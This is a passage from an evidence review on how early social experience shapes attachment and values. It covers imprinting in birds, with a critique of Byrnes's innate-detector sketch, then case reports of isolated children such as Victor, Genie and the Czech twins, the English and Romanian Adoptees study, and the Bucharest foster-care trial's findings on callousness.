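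Kendrick and his colleagues attributed the effect to the emotional bond between mother and son. But a foster mother also provides milk, a smell and a voice, and the experiment did not separate these from the bond. Her influence was also selective. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that fostered animals of both sexes played and groomed like their foster species, but fought, browsed, climbed and called like their own.

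The sex difference doesn't hold for mammals in general. In *Developmental Social Environment Imprints Female Preference for Male Song in Mice*, female mice that grew up with their own strain preferred the songs of males from another strain, while females raised by foster parents from that other strain preferred their own strain's songs. Both groups favoured songs unlike those of the strain that had reared them. Females that grew up without a father had no preference.

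### Byrnes's sketch of an imprinting circuit

Imprinting raises a puzzle about how genes can build a drive towards something they can't describe. They can't specify what a particular mother will look like, or which brain cells will come to represent her. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests a solution with a simple innate detector that trains a learned one:

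1. The brain contains a set of connections that learns to give whatever the gosling is seeing a score for "mother". Its output goes along a genetically fixed route to the hypothalamus and brainstem.
2. For a few hours after hatching, a simple visual processor in the brainstem, called the optic tectum in birds, looks for anything roughly mother-like. When it detects something, it sends a training signal, and the connections change so that the current sight will get a high score in future.
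3. When the sensitive period ends, the training signal stops for good. The learned detector keeps whatever settings it has.
4. The brainstem then rewards the gosling for being near and looking at things that score highly. The gosling can also use the score to plan how to reach its mother.

A rough innate picture of the mother is enough for imprinting, because it only has to work for a few hours, in a place where the mother is the most likely match. Anyone who copied the circuit into an AI would therefore have to control what the AI encountered during those hours.

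Byrnes offers this as an exercise and says he has not read the imprinting literature closely. His sketch fits the lesion evidence that a crude bias and a learning system are separate, but some details fit less well. He puts the sensitive period for geese at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, whereas the period in chicks usually lasts days and depends partly on what they have seen. A detector that stopped learning for good also couldn't switch to a second object and then a third. Byrnes could fix this by letting the training signal fade or restart instead of stopping permanently.

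The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the role of the innate bias. Horn, Johnson and Bolhuis thought that the bias directs the chick to a suitable object, and that the chick then learns to prefer that object through exposure. In Byrnes's sketch, an object can become "mother" only if the innate detector responds to it. Chicks imprint readily on red boxes, so the detector would have to respond to almost anything conspicuous. The experiment with electrical pulses is also hard to explain with his sketch, because the chicks acquired a preference from stimulation of the IMM, not from seeing something mother-like.

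It is also unclear whether the bias comes from the optic tectum. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* cites indirect evidence that it does, but McCabe describes a study that found no significant difference in tectal activity between chicks with and without the bias. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, found that a stuffed hen activated part of the amygdala in chicks with no visual experience. These findings don't rule out the general idea that an innate detector trains a learned one, because this could happen in other parts of the brain.

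### Whom to follow and what is right

Imprinting shows that a short experience can give an innate drive its object, even one very different from the one the drive evolved for. It doesn't show that human values develop the same way. Human newborns can't follow anyone, and their attachments take months to form. And a duckling can stay close to its mother without caring whether she is well.

Another difference is that a bird imprints on something it can see, hear or smell, whereas fairness has no particular appearance. Ducklings can learn some abstract features, though. After about half an hour with a pair of matching objects, they preferred new matching pairs to mismatched ones, and ducklings trained on mismatched pairs preferred new mismatched pairs. But recognising that two shapes match is very different from thinking that two people deserve equal treatment.

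An early bond could still affect a child's values indirectly. If children adopt values on other people's word, as Carruthers suggests, it matters whom they stay close to and trust. A girl who adores her grandmother may come to share her views on honesty or religion, but she would have to learn those views from what her grandmother says and does.

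## Case reports: feral and severely isolated children

Researchers can raise a chick in isolation but not a child, so the closest evidence about children comes from a few whom adults abandoned, hid or locked away. Those who studied these children mostly wanted to know whether they could still learn to talk, so they recorded speech and intelligence in detail. The evidence about affection, guilt and fairness comes mainly from incidents that a teacher or carer happened to write down.

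### Victor of Aveyron

In 1799 three hunters in southern France caught a boy of 11 or 12 as he climbed a tree to get away from them. People had seen him in the same woods a few years earlier, naked and looking for acorns and roots. He escaped, spent part of the winter in the mountains in a ragged shirt, and then walked into a house of his own accord. Officials sent him to Paris, where Jean Itard, a doctor at the institution for the deaf, took charge of his education and named him Victor. *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l’Aveyron* (Itard, 2011) reprints the reports Itard wrote on him in 1801 and 1806.

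Victor never learned to speak. For more than a year Itard sat opposite him pulling faces, hoping Victor would copy the movements of his lips and tongue and eventually the sounds, but Victor produced only a few shapeless syllables. He could say *lait* (milk), but according to *Wild and isolated children and the critical age issue for language learning*, he generally said it when someone gave him milk and did not really use it to ask for any. He did follow spoken instructions for household chores and learned to use signs to name objects and express his needs.

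Victor made more progress in affection. At first he took no interest in who fed him, and he parted without regret from an old peasant who had treated him like a son. Madame Guérin then looked after him, and he seemed to grow fond of her. Itard doubted this, because the warmth of Victor's greetings depended less on how long she had been away than on what he had gone without in the meantime. Itard later changed his mind. Victor had run away again, and the police had held him for two weeks. When Madame Guérin came to collect him, he turned pale and briefly fainted, then revived in her arms with cries of joy.

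One of Victor's jobs was to lay the table. When Madame Guérin's husband fell ill and left the house, Victor kept setting a place for him every day, including the day Monsieur Guérin died. When Victor saw Madame Guérin's distress, he put the things back in the cupboard and never set that place again. Itard wasn't sure whether Victor had understood her grief or only realized that he had done something wrong.

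Victor also showed signs of guilt. In fits of rage during adolescence, he sometimes bit or scratched Madame Guérin, then asked to kiss the arm or hand he had bitten. This looks like remorse, though he may also have wanted to make peace with someone he depended on. Itard concluded that Victor was still basically selfish. He liked to help when it required no sacrifice, but he had no pity, and when he seemed to share Madame Guérin's sadness, Itard thought he was only copying her, as a small child cries when its mother does.

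### Did Victor have a sense of justice?

Victor used to openly take any food he liked. When Itard punished him for it, he began to steal secretly. Itard then had the household steal from Victor, by snatching fruit out of his hands or emptying his pockets, and Victor stopped stealing. Itard realized that this didn't show that Victor understood justice, because he might only have been afraid of losing more food.

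Itard tested Victor's sense of justice by punishing him for nothing. Victor had worked well for over two hours and plainly expected a reward. Itard suddenly looked stern, threw Victor's exercise books around the room and dragged him by the arm towards a dark closet that had sometimes served as his prison. Victor went quietly as far as the doorway, then braced his hands and feet against the frame. When Itard tried to lift him, he struggled furiously and finally bit Itard's hand, leaving deep marks. Itard was delighted, because he considered the bite incontestable proof that Victor could now feel the difference between justice and injustice.

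Itard had one good reason for thinking so. Victor had never resisted the same punishment when he deserved it, so fear of the closet can't fully explain the bite. But Itard had also wrecked Victor's work without warning and used all his strength on him, and frustration alone could have provoked the bite. Even pigeons may attack a neighbour when food they have learned to expect stops coming. Itard tried the experiment only once, and he described it in a report asking the government to go on supporting Victor.

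Victor had probably learned that good work led to praise and bad behaviour led to being shut in the closet, and he objected when Itard broke this rule at his expense. That is only a small part of a sense of justice. Someone who values fairness also minds when other people are wronged, and Itard's account of Victor's feelings includes no example of this. Treating Madame Guérin unfairly in front of Victor would have been a better test.

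The origin of Victor's expectation is also unclear. Itard first wrote that he had given Victor the feeling of justice, then corrected himself and said that he had provoked its development. The experiment can't show which description is right, because by then Victor had spent years among people who rewarded and punished him.

### Children hidden at home

In *Final Note on a Case of Extreme Isolation*, the sociologist Kingsley Davis (1947) compares two American girls, whom he calls Anna and Isabelle. Their families had hidden them because their mothers were unmarried. The girls were born about a month apart, and both were around six when outsiders found them.

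Anna spent her first months moving between homes because her grandfather refused to have her in his house. From the age of five and a half months she lived in an attic-like room on his farm. Her mother fed her almost nothing but cow's milk and gave her barely enough care to keep her alive. When outsiders removed her, just before she turned six, she couldn't walk, talk or feed herself, and she was so apathetic that they could hardly tell if she could hear. She went to a county home and then to a home for children with learning disabilities. She began to speak at about nine. By the time she died of an illness at ten, she talked mainly in phrases and had the mental level of a child of about two and a half. But she had a pleasant disposition, loved a doll and tried to help other children.

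Isabelle had spent most of her time in a dark room with her mother, who was deaf and couldn't speak, and the two communicated by gesture. At six and a half, Isabelle had rickets, made only a croaking sound, and reacted to strangers, especially men, with fear and hostility. Specialists then trained her intensively. She took a week to attempt a sound, but within about two months of that she was putting sentences together, and 16 months later she knew 1,500 to 2,000 words. By eight and a half she had reached a normal level for her age. Davis, who met her, found her bright and cheerful. Her teachers said that at 14 she took part in school activities like the other pupils, but Davis gives no examples of guilt or sharing.

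Davis thought that Isabelle's recovery made it more likely that Anna had been disabled from birth. Anna's mother scored 50 on one IQ test. But he also pointed out that Anna never received the kind of expert teaching Isabelle did, and that Isabelle's rapid progress seemed to follow from learning to speak. He didn't discuss the fact that Isabelle, unlike Anna, had her mother for company.

The best-known modern case is a girl called Genie, whom the authorities in Los Angeles County found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her shut in a bedroom since she was about 20 months old, often tied to a child's toilet seat, and beat her if she made a noise. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for several years, reported in 1977 that Genie had learned many words and could combine them but had mastered little grammar. Genie became attached to several of the people who looked after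 her. Researchers published far more about her language than about whether she shared things or felt guilty, so her case is of limited use for understanding values.

Genie's case isn't clear evidence about language either. Researchers disagreed about whether she had an intellectual disability from birth. The linguist Peter Jones argued in 1995 that Curtiss's later descriptions of Genie's grammar were more pessimistic than her own earlier data justified. After the research funding ended, Genie lived in a series of foster homes and was mistreated in at least one of them, and her speech declined. Her poor outcome as an adult may therefore be partly due to what happened after she was found.

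### Children who had each other

*Severe Deprivation in Twins* (Koluchova, 1972) describes identical twin boys in Czechoslovakia whose mother died soon after they were born. They spent their first 11 months in a children's home, and records show that they developed normally there. At about 18 months, they went to live with their father and his new wife. For the next five and a half years the couple kept them in an unheated closet and often locked them in the cellar. They went hungry, both adults beat them, and their stepmother forbade the other four children to talk to them.

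The twins could barely walk and had a mental age of about three when the authorities removed them at seven. They used gestures with each other and could repeat only two or three words at a time. They didn't understand what pictures were. At first they approached adults indiscriminately, as children from orphanages often do.

Two unmarried sisters took the twins in when they were eight, and one became their foster mother. They formed deep bonds with the family, and when Koluchova first visited she had to reassure them that she wouldn't take them away. Their IQ scores rose from 80 and 72 at the age of eight to 95 and 93 at 11. *Koluchova's twins* (1976), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that their speech had become normal, that they were popular, and that they had an IQ of 100 at 14. Both men now have children and grandchildren, according to *Jarmila Koluchová* (2022),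 an obituary that gives her daughter as its source.

Koluchova concentrated on the boys' intelligence and relationships, and didn't test their views on sharing or fairness. The boys called their stepmother "that unkind lady", which is a kind of moral judgement, but like Victor's bite, it was a response to how they had been treated.

The best evidence about fairness comes from six German-Jewish orphans who grew up in the Terezín concentration camp. They arrived when they were between six months and a year old, after the Nazis had deported and murdered their parents. Other prisoners looked after them in a ward for motherless children. They had no toys there and could play outdoors only in a bare yard, according to the '45 Aid Society's *Bulldogs Bank*. After the war, staff from the psychoanalyst Anna Freud's nursery cared for them together for a year in an English country house. Freud and Sophie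 Dann, one of the carers, published a study of them in 1951.

The Therapeutic Care Journal's *'An Experiment in Group Upbringing' by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann* summarizes the study. The children, who were about three, destroyed all their toys on arrival and bit, hit or spat at the adults. They were loyal to each other. If one child didn't want to go for a walk, the others wouldn't go without her, and they insisted that everyone got the same. Within a few weeks they demanded that the staff take turns and share too. By the spring they had become considerate towards the adults, though their relationships with each other always mattered more. They arrived speaking German and Czech, and within months they all spoke English, with some odd grammar.

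This is better evidence of fairness than Victor's bite, because the children wanted equal shares for each other as well as for themselves. But they also argued over spoons, swore at each other, and sometimes treated one girl, Leah, worse than the rest. The Therapeutic Care Journal describes their sense of fairness as unusual before adolescence, but this is probably an exaggeration, since three-year-olds in ordinary families also object to unequal shares. It is more surprising that children who had no parents and had spent years in institutions developed a sense of fairness at all.

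Adult prisoners had kept the children alive, though, and may have taught them to divide scarce food equally. Ruth, the one child who became jealous of the others, had already had a close relationship with an adult. According to the '45 Aid Society, the children were also upset when a worker who had travelled with them left after a few weeks, so they can't have been indifferent to every adult. Someone who signed as one of the six commented under the Therapeutic Care Journal's article that it contains many mistakes.

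### Companions and age at discovery

| Case | Age when found | Company | Affection and fairness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terezín children | About 3 | Each other and adult prisoners | Loyal to each other, insisted on equal shares | Learned English within months |
| Isabelle | About 6½ | Her mother | Cheerful, joined in at school | Normal level by 8½ |
| Czech twins | 7 | Each other | Deep bonds with foster family | Became normal |
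| Anna | Nearly 6 | Almost none | Tried to help other children | Phrases by age 10 |
| Victor | 11 or 12 | None known | Attached to his carer, little pity | Almost no speech |
| Genie | 13 | Almost none | Attached to several carers | Many words, little grammar |

All the children who had company recovered well, but they were also all seven or younger when rescuers found them. Victor and Genie were both alone and found late, so the table can't show whether company or early rescue made the difference. Anna and Isabelle were found at about the same age, and Isabelle, who had a companion, did much better. But the two were also taught differently and may have differed in inborn ability.

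A child who had company but was found late would help to separate the two explanations. Itard mentions a possible case, a girl captured near Châlons in 1731 who had lived in the woods with another girl. She learned to speak and could describe her earlier life, and Itard credited her companion for this. But he thought the story was so badly told that very little of it was worth keeping. The girl is also said to have killed her companion in a quarrel over a rosary, which would mean that having company did not keep her from violence.

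Koluchova believed that the twins coped better together than either would have done alone. The *British Medical Journal*'s editorial raises this possibility too, but also the possibility that 18 months of reasonable care before the abuse had protected them. If a companion does help, the companion need not be able to teach, since neither twin could have taught the other to speak properly or explained any rule of the outside world. Perhaps the twins were attached to each other, and the foster family could build on that attachment later.

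### Weaknesses of the evidence

Some cases are too unreliable to use. J. A. L. Singh, a missionary who ran an orphanage in Midnapore, India, claimed that in 1920 he had taken two girls, Amala and Kamala, from a wolves' den. He said that they moved on all fours and howled at night, and that Kamala gradually became affectionate and learned some words. Davis took the story seriously enough to write a foreword to the book that contained Singh's diary. The sociologist William Ogburn and the anthropologist Nirmal Bose investigated in the 1950s and could not confirm the story of the den. In 2007 the French surgeon Serge Aroles concluded that Singh had written the supposedly daily diary after both girls were dead, and that the photographs were staged. The girls may have been abandoned children with disabilities. Without a trustworthy account of their earlier lives, researchers cannot attribute anything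 about how they turned out to wolves or isolation.

The other cases have better witnesses, but some of those witnesses had a stake in the result. Itard wanted to show that people owe their minds to society, and Mannoni argues in *Itard and his Savage* that Itard took his teaching methods from the philosophy of his day. The twins' history is more reliable because it was examined in court. A panel of specialists followed the boys for six months to test their stepmother's claim that they had been defective from birth, and the boys' own memories later matched the facts established at the trial.

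When an isolated child fails to recover, it is hard to rule out a disability that predated the isolation. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel judged Victor incapable of learning. Itard proved him wrong, but Victor may still have had a disability, which might even have been why someone abandoned him. Hunger and violence are other possible causes of a child's poor recovery. Anna's slow development could have come from isolation, malnutrition, inherited disability, poor teaching or several of these together. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar children who had experienced some of them and not others, which a single case doesn't allow.

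Recovery is easier to interpret, because it doesn't matter which hardship had held the child back. The twins had gone hungry, been beaten and lived cut off from everyone but each other, yet they formed close bonds and eventually had families of their own. Their recovery shows that a child can still become attached to others after such treatment, even when it lasts until age seven. Isabelle's recovery shows the same for speech. Davis guessed that full recovery becomes impossible at some age before 15, perhaps as early as ten, but he had no cases that could establish the limit.

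Isabelle and the twins had some company, so their recoveries don't show that a child can come to care about others without any. They also don't show how many deprived children would recover. To find that out, researchers need to follow groups of deprived children into later life, whether or not anything remarkable happens to them.

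## Adoption cohorts: children who left orphanages

In the late 1930s, the psychiatrist John Bowlby noticed that some children who came to his London clinic for stealing seemed to care about nobody. Neither punishment nor praise had any effect on them. In an account that Nursery World quotes, he recalled that most of them had spent at least six months apart from their mother, or from an established foster mother, before age five. Bowlby called them "affectionless" and came to believe that the separation had damaged their characters.

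His paper "Forty-four juvenile thieves" (1944) compared 44 children who stole with 44 who had come to the clinic for other reasons. He classed 14 of the thieves as affectionless. *Forty-four juvenile thieves revisited* (Follan and Minnis, 2010) counted early, prolonged separations in his case descriptions of 12 of these 14 children, but of only seven of the other 74. Vaia's study guide, *Forty Four Juvenile Thieves*, reports that 17 of the 44 thieves had been separated, which leaves five among the 30 who weren't affectionless. Separation was therefore linked much more closely to being affectionless than to stealing.

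These numbers don't show that separation was the cause. Bowlby interviewed the families himself and decided which children were affectionless, so his expectations could have influenced his judgements. Every child in the study was a clinic patient, and a child who had coped well with a separation would have had no reason to be there. All 12 separated affectionless children had also either moved repeatedly or suffered in some other way while they were away, for instance because their parents didn't visit them in hospital. Betty, a five-year-old who kept stealing pennies, went into foster care at seven months and passed through several foster homes and a convent school, where the foster parents and staff reportedly treated her harshly. Follan and Minnis suspect that maltreatment did more harm to such children than separation did.

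Bowlby nevertheless concluded that every child needs a warm and continuous relationship with its mother or a permanent substitute. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, his evidence came largely from his study of young thieves and some weak studies of children in institutions. The psychiatrist Michael Rutter became a leading critic of the idea. In *Maternal Deprivation Reconsidered* (1972), he pointed out that the term "maternal deprivation" covered many experiences, and that people blamed it for conditions as varied as delinquency, depression and dwarfism. His book *Maternal Deprivation Reassessed*, from the same year, distinguished losing a bond from never forming one. It also linked antisocial behaviour more to family conflict than to separation itself.

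### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

Rutter later studied children most of whom had never had a close caregiver. After Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell at the end of 1989, British families adopted children from Romania's orphanages, and Rutter followed 165 Romanian adoptees as they grew up. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports how they were doing at ages 22 to 25.

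Most of the children had entered an institution soon after birth. Hygiene was extremely poor, food was scarce, and the children received little individual care and had little to do. They were between two weeks and 43 months old when they reached Britain, and most were severely delayed. Their new families were mostly well off and stable, and only one adoption broke down before the child turned 18.

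The comparison group consisted of 52 children who had not experienced deprivation and had been adopted by British families within the UK before the age of six months. Comparing adoptees with other adoptees helps separate the effects of the orphanages from those of adoption. The design also has an advantage over studies of neglect within families, where the neglect often continues for years and the parents also pass on their genes. In this study, the deprivation ended on a known date, and unrelated adults then raised the children.

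Researchers assessed the children at six, 11 and 15, and again as young adults. They tested IQ and interviewed the parents, who also filled in questionnaires. From age 11, the adoptees also rated their own emotional and conduct problems. For every outcome except IQ, the researchers looked at three types of symptom and counted someone as having the problem if they showed at least two. For conduct problems, the three were dishonesty, fighting and defiance.

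### The break at six months

Children who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems as the UK adoptees on most measures and at most ages. The risk of problems rose steeply among those with six to 12 months of deprivation. Researchers therefore divide the Romanian adoptees into two groups, 67 who had less than six months of deprivation and 98 who had more.

The first group may make a short stay look slightly safer than it was, because 21 of the 67 children came straight from their families and had never lived in an institution. But the other 46 had lived in the same terrible conditions as the rest, and they can't have done very badly if the group as a whole was hard to tell apart from the UK adoptees.

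Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that timing and duration overlap in their data too, so six months could be either the age by which ordinary care needs to begin or the amount of deprivation that most babies can withstand at any age. Children who stayed longer also went through more months of hunger and boredom, so the break does not by itself show that they missed their chance to attach to someone, even though it comes at roughly the age when infants start to form attachments.

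### How the adoptees developed

The table compares adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions with the UK adoptees.

| Outcome | Age 6 | Age 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinhibited social engagement | More common | More common |
| Autism-like features | More common | More common |
| Inattention and overactivity | More common | More common |
| IQ below 80 | Much more common | No clear difference |
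| Emotional problems | No clear difference | More common |
| Conduct problems (parents' ratings) | No clear difference | More common |
| Conduct problems (own ratings) | Not collected | No clear difference |

The first three problems appeared early and persisted. At the last assessment, 35% of the long-deprived group showed disinhibited engagement, compared with 6% of the UK adoptees. The long-deprived group was also more likely to be unemployed (36% compared with 14%) and to have used mental health services between the ages of 15 and 23 (43% compared with about 10%).

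The autism-like features surprised researchers, because autism is strongly heritable. Rutter called the pattern, in which children had trouble communicating and often had obsessive interests or habits, "quasi-autism". He first thought it tended to fade, but it has lasted longer than he expected. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) followed up 26 adoptees who had shown the pattern as children. As adults they still had more autistic symptoms and attention problems than the other adoptees, and many were out of work, though they were no less satisfied with their lives. People who have trouble following a conversation may seem cold when they aren't, which makes it harder to judge how much these adoptees care about others.

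Low IQ, by contrast, was far more common in the long-deprived group at ages six and 11, but the difference had disappeared by young adulthood. At least one serious effect of early deprivation could therefore fade more than a decade after the children left the orphanages, which is a good reason not to treat the six-month break as the end of a critical period for development in general.

At six, emotional problems were almost equally common in all the groups, but as young adults the long-deprived group had three to four times the rate of the others. Golm, Maughan and colleagues, in *Why does early childhood deprivation increase adult risk for depression and anxiety*, traced a path from attention problems, autism-like features and disinhibition at six, through unemployment and poor friendships, to depression and anxiety in the twenties. They also tested whether deprivation had made the adoptees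 more sensitive to stress, but the results were inconclusive. If the first explanation is right, some of the adult distress came from what happened after childhood, and help with work or friendships might have prevented it.

Outcomes also varied widely within the long-deprived group. Fifteen people, or 21%, had none of the measured problems at any age. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suspect that genes help explain this resilience. Another possibility is that a few children received more attention than the rest, perhaps from a nurse who had a favourite, but nobody recorded how staff treated each child.

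### Disinhibited engagement and concern for others

Follan and Minnis noticed that Bowlby's affectionless children could be charming at the clinic. Betty's mother found her undemonstrative, but clinic staff described her engaging smile and the twinkle in her eye. Psychiatrists today might see this contrast as disinhibited engagement, which raises the question of whether such friendliness towards strangers goes with indifference to everyone else.

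Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues (2017), in *Adult disinhibited social engagement in adoptees exposed to extreme institutional deprivation*, examined this behaviour in the Romanian adoptees as young adults. They asked parents whether the adoptee was too friendly with strangers, asked strangers intrusive questions, failed to notice social boundaries, disclosed too much or lacked wariness. None of these behaviours involves harming people or ignoring their distress.

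The disinhibited adoptees also rated their relationships with their parents about as secure as the other adoptees did. At six, they had been less likely to be securely attached, but 53% still were, compared with 79% of the rest. Kennedy and colleagues found no sign that disinhibition by itself made adult life worse, and some of the adoptees had found jobs, for example in sales, where being open with strangers was useful.

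Disinhibition may have helped children in the orphanages, where a child who approached every adult probably got more attention than one who waited for a particular nurse. It would then be a response to the surroundings, as in Belsky's account of harsh care. It could equally have arisen because the children had no chance to learn the difference between familiar people and strangers. It lasted for 20 years after adoption, which is consistent with both explanations.

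### Conduct problems and callousness

Few of the Romanian adoptees became thieves or bullies, although Bowlby's theory suggests that many of them should have. Conduct problems were no more common in the long-deprived group at six, when their other difficulties were already obvious. But by young adulthood, the parents of long-deprived adoptees reported significantly more dishonesty, fighting and defiance than the parents of UK adoptees. The adoptees' own ratings showed no difference at 11, at 15 or in adulthood.

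Either set of ratings could be wrong. The parents knew about the orphanages and may have expected trouble, while adoptees who lied or got into fights may have preferred not to report it. But even if the parents were right, the timing doesn't fit a conscience that failed to form in infancy, because a child without one should have been harder to manage at six, too. The later conduct problems, like depression, might result from struggling at work and with friends.

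People can behave well without caring about others, so callous-unemotional traits are better evidence than conduct. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder*, sent the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits to the families shortly after the assessment at 15. They classed roughly the top fifth of scorers as high. Parents' answers placed 22 adoptees in this group, and 19 of them did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis that requires a persistent pattern of serious misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that supportive adoptive families may have kept callous teenagers from acting badly. But high traits without conduct disorder are also common among children who weren't adopted from orphanages. A large British survey they cite found no conduct disorder in about 75% of children with high callous-unemotional traits.

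Kumsta and colleagues concluded that deprivation can produce these traits, but their results only weakly support this. They defined "high" relative to their own sample, so about a fifth of the adoptees would have scored high whatever the effect of deprivation. High scorers did not differ significantly from the others in how long they had spent in institutions, although the difference was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08).

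The adult scores are more informative. In the data of Kennedy and colleagues, parents rated adoptees' callousness on a scale from 0 to 72. Long-deprived adoptees with disinhibited engagement averaged about 33, those without it about 21, and adoptees with little or no deprivation 20. The long-deprived adoptees as a group averaged about 25, so they do seem to have been somewhat more callous, but almost all of the difference came from the disinhibited minority.

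The disinhibited adoptees also had many more attention problems and autism-like features, which could raise the callousness score without any lack of concern, since some of the items are about working hard or showing emotion. Their scores therefore don't mean that disinhibition is a form of callousness. The scores are consistent with a real loss of concern in some of the most affected adoptees, but they also show that most people who spent more than six months in these orphanages grew up with about as much concern for others as their parents would expect from anyone else.

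The adult follow-up did not include a test of sharing, a measure of moral judgement or a questionnaire about values. The researchers wanted to compare the same problems over time, so they could use only what they had measured when the children were six. For the assessment at age 15, they used the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which also includes questions about whether a child is kind and helpful, but the 2017 paper doesn't report those answers. Its results therefore don't show whether the adoptees value fairness or would give up something for a stranger.

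Concern for others often depends on recognising their emotions. In 2004 the psychologists Alison Wismer Fries and Seth Pollak tested this skill in another group of adoptees by showing photographs of faces to children whom American families had adopted from Eastern European institutions. These children had more difficulty than other children in identifying expressions and in matching faces to happy, sad and frightening situations, but they did as well with anger. This suggests that they had missed some experience of the other emotions. It also suggests that deprivation had not made them especially good at recognising anger, as it might have if it had worked as a cue of danger.

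### Who left the orphanages and who stayed in the study

Adoption studies can give misleading results if families choose the healthiest children. British parents could have preferred babies who smiled or looked strong, and the study didn't follow the children who stayed behind in Romania. So the adoptees may have done better than a typical child from the same orphanages would have in the same homes.

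Selection is less of a problem for the comparison between short and long stays. How long children had spent in an institution depended largely on their age when Ceaușescu fell, not on how well they were developing. The two Romanian groups did not differ significantly in birthweight or in a small set of genes linked to developmental problems. Researchers knew little about whether the mothers had smoked, drunk or taken drugs during pregnancy, but there is no obvious reason why mothers of the older children would have done so much more often. Deaths may even have made the long-deprived group hardier, since by some estimates 40% of the children in these institutions died each winter, and the weakest were presumably the most likely to die.

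By the last assessment, the study had lost about a quarter of each group, leaving 39 UK adoptees, 50 Romanian adoptees with short stays and 72 with long ones. For most outcomes, those who left did not seem very different from those who stayed. At 15, for example, 22% of those who later dropped out had shown disinhibited engagement, compared with 18% of those who stayed. Missing responses are more of a concern for parents' ratings of emotional problems. Golm and colleagues found that parents were more likely to return these ratings if the adoptee had been anxious at 15, which could make adult distress look more common than it was. Parents were also more likely to return them if the adoptee had shown few autistic symptoms at six, which could have the opposite effect.

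With only 72 people in the long-deprived group, the study could easily miss a modest effect on conduct or callousness. It also can't completely rule out differences that existed before the children entered the orphanages. Random assignment can deal with this second problem. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) used data from the randomized trial in Bucharest to study callousness at age 12 in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys*.

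## The randomized trial of foster care in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 and is still the only trial to have randomly assigned children to foster care or institutional care. Its leaders, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, screened 187 young children in the city's six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The remaining 136 were about 22 months old on average and had spent 89% of their lives in an institution.

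The researchers wrote each child's identifier on a slip of paper and drew the slips from a hat, keeping siblings together. Half the children went to foster families, and the other half received "care as usual", which at first meant staying where they were. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the team also recruited 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own families in Bucharest.

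Bucharest had hardly any foster care, so the researchers advertised for foster parents and chose 56 families. Social workers, who consulted clinicians in the United States every week, supported the families and encouraged them to commit to the child as well as meet its practical needs. The trial therefore tested unusually good foster care. *Psychopathology in young children in two types of foster care* reports that, at age four and a half, girls in these homes had milder symptoms of anxiety and depression than girls in the government's own foster homes, though the children had not been randomly assigned to the two types of home.

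### Counting children by their original group

Many of the children later changed placements. The researchers left placement decisions to the Romanian authorities, who were setting up their own foster care. In the early years of the trial, 18 children from the care-as-usual group went to government foster homes, seven to adoptive families and two back to their biological families. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King and colleagues, 2023) reports that all but 13 of the group had moved to a family by the age of 18. More than half of the foster care group had left their original foster family by then.

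The researchers nevertheless analysed every child in the group to which the child was randomly assigned, an approach called intention to treat. For example, a boy assigned to care as usual but adopted at three still counted in the care-as-usual group at 12. His adoptive parents may have picked him because he was bright or affectionate, so if the researchers had moved all such children into the family group, the two groups would no longer have been alike at the start.

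Children's later moves made the groups' experiences more similar. The trial therefore compares getting a good family at about age two with getting one later or, in a few cases, never, so it probably understates the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

### Callousness at 12

Humphreys and colleagues studied callous-unemotional traits in 95 of the children when they were between 12 and 13, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. The children from institutions had higher levels of these traits. Boys in the foster care group scored significantly lower than boys in the care-as-usual group, but foster care made no significant difference among the girls.

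*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reviews earlier studies of people who grew up in care and finds raised levels of callousness on average. Those studies had not measured the traits before children entered care, so it was hard to tell whether care was the cause. Random assignment largely avoids this problem, because any callousness that the Bucharest boys had inherited, or had developed by 22 months, should have been about equally common in both groups.

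The researchers had also filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and rated the caregivers' warmth and their response to the child's distress. The response to distress helped explain why the foster boys were less callous, but warmth did not. A warm caregiver might still tell a boy to stop crying when he falls over. Perhaps children who are helped when they are distressed learn that other people in distress need help too.

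This part of the finding is less certain because the trial randomly assigned children to foster care, but not to caregivers who responded well to distress. Those caregivers may also have provided better homes in other ways. The children may also have influenced how their caregivers responded, since a boy who already showed little emotion at three would have given his caregiver less distress to respond to.

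### How far to trust a result in boys

The callousness result must be based on only about 50 boys, because *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence* (Humphreys, Miron and colleagues, 2018) had complete data at age 12 on 25 boys in foster care and 26 in care as usual. With groups of this size, a difference usually has to reach nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and researchers have an 80% chance of detecting it only if the true difference is about 0.8. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate its size.

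The contrast with girls is even weaker evidence. Foster care could have had the same effect on both sexes and reached statistical significance in only one by chance. To show that boys benefited more, researchers need to test the difference between the two effects. The trial has also measured dozens of outcomes, often separately for boys and girls, so some results confined to one sex would appear by chance. Overly favorable reports from foster parents are a less likely explanation, because foster parents would presumably have described the girls too favorably as well.

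The result is moderately good evidence that moving to a family at about age two can make some children less callous, but poor evidence that only boys benefit. No other trial has tested either claim.

### Attachment after placement

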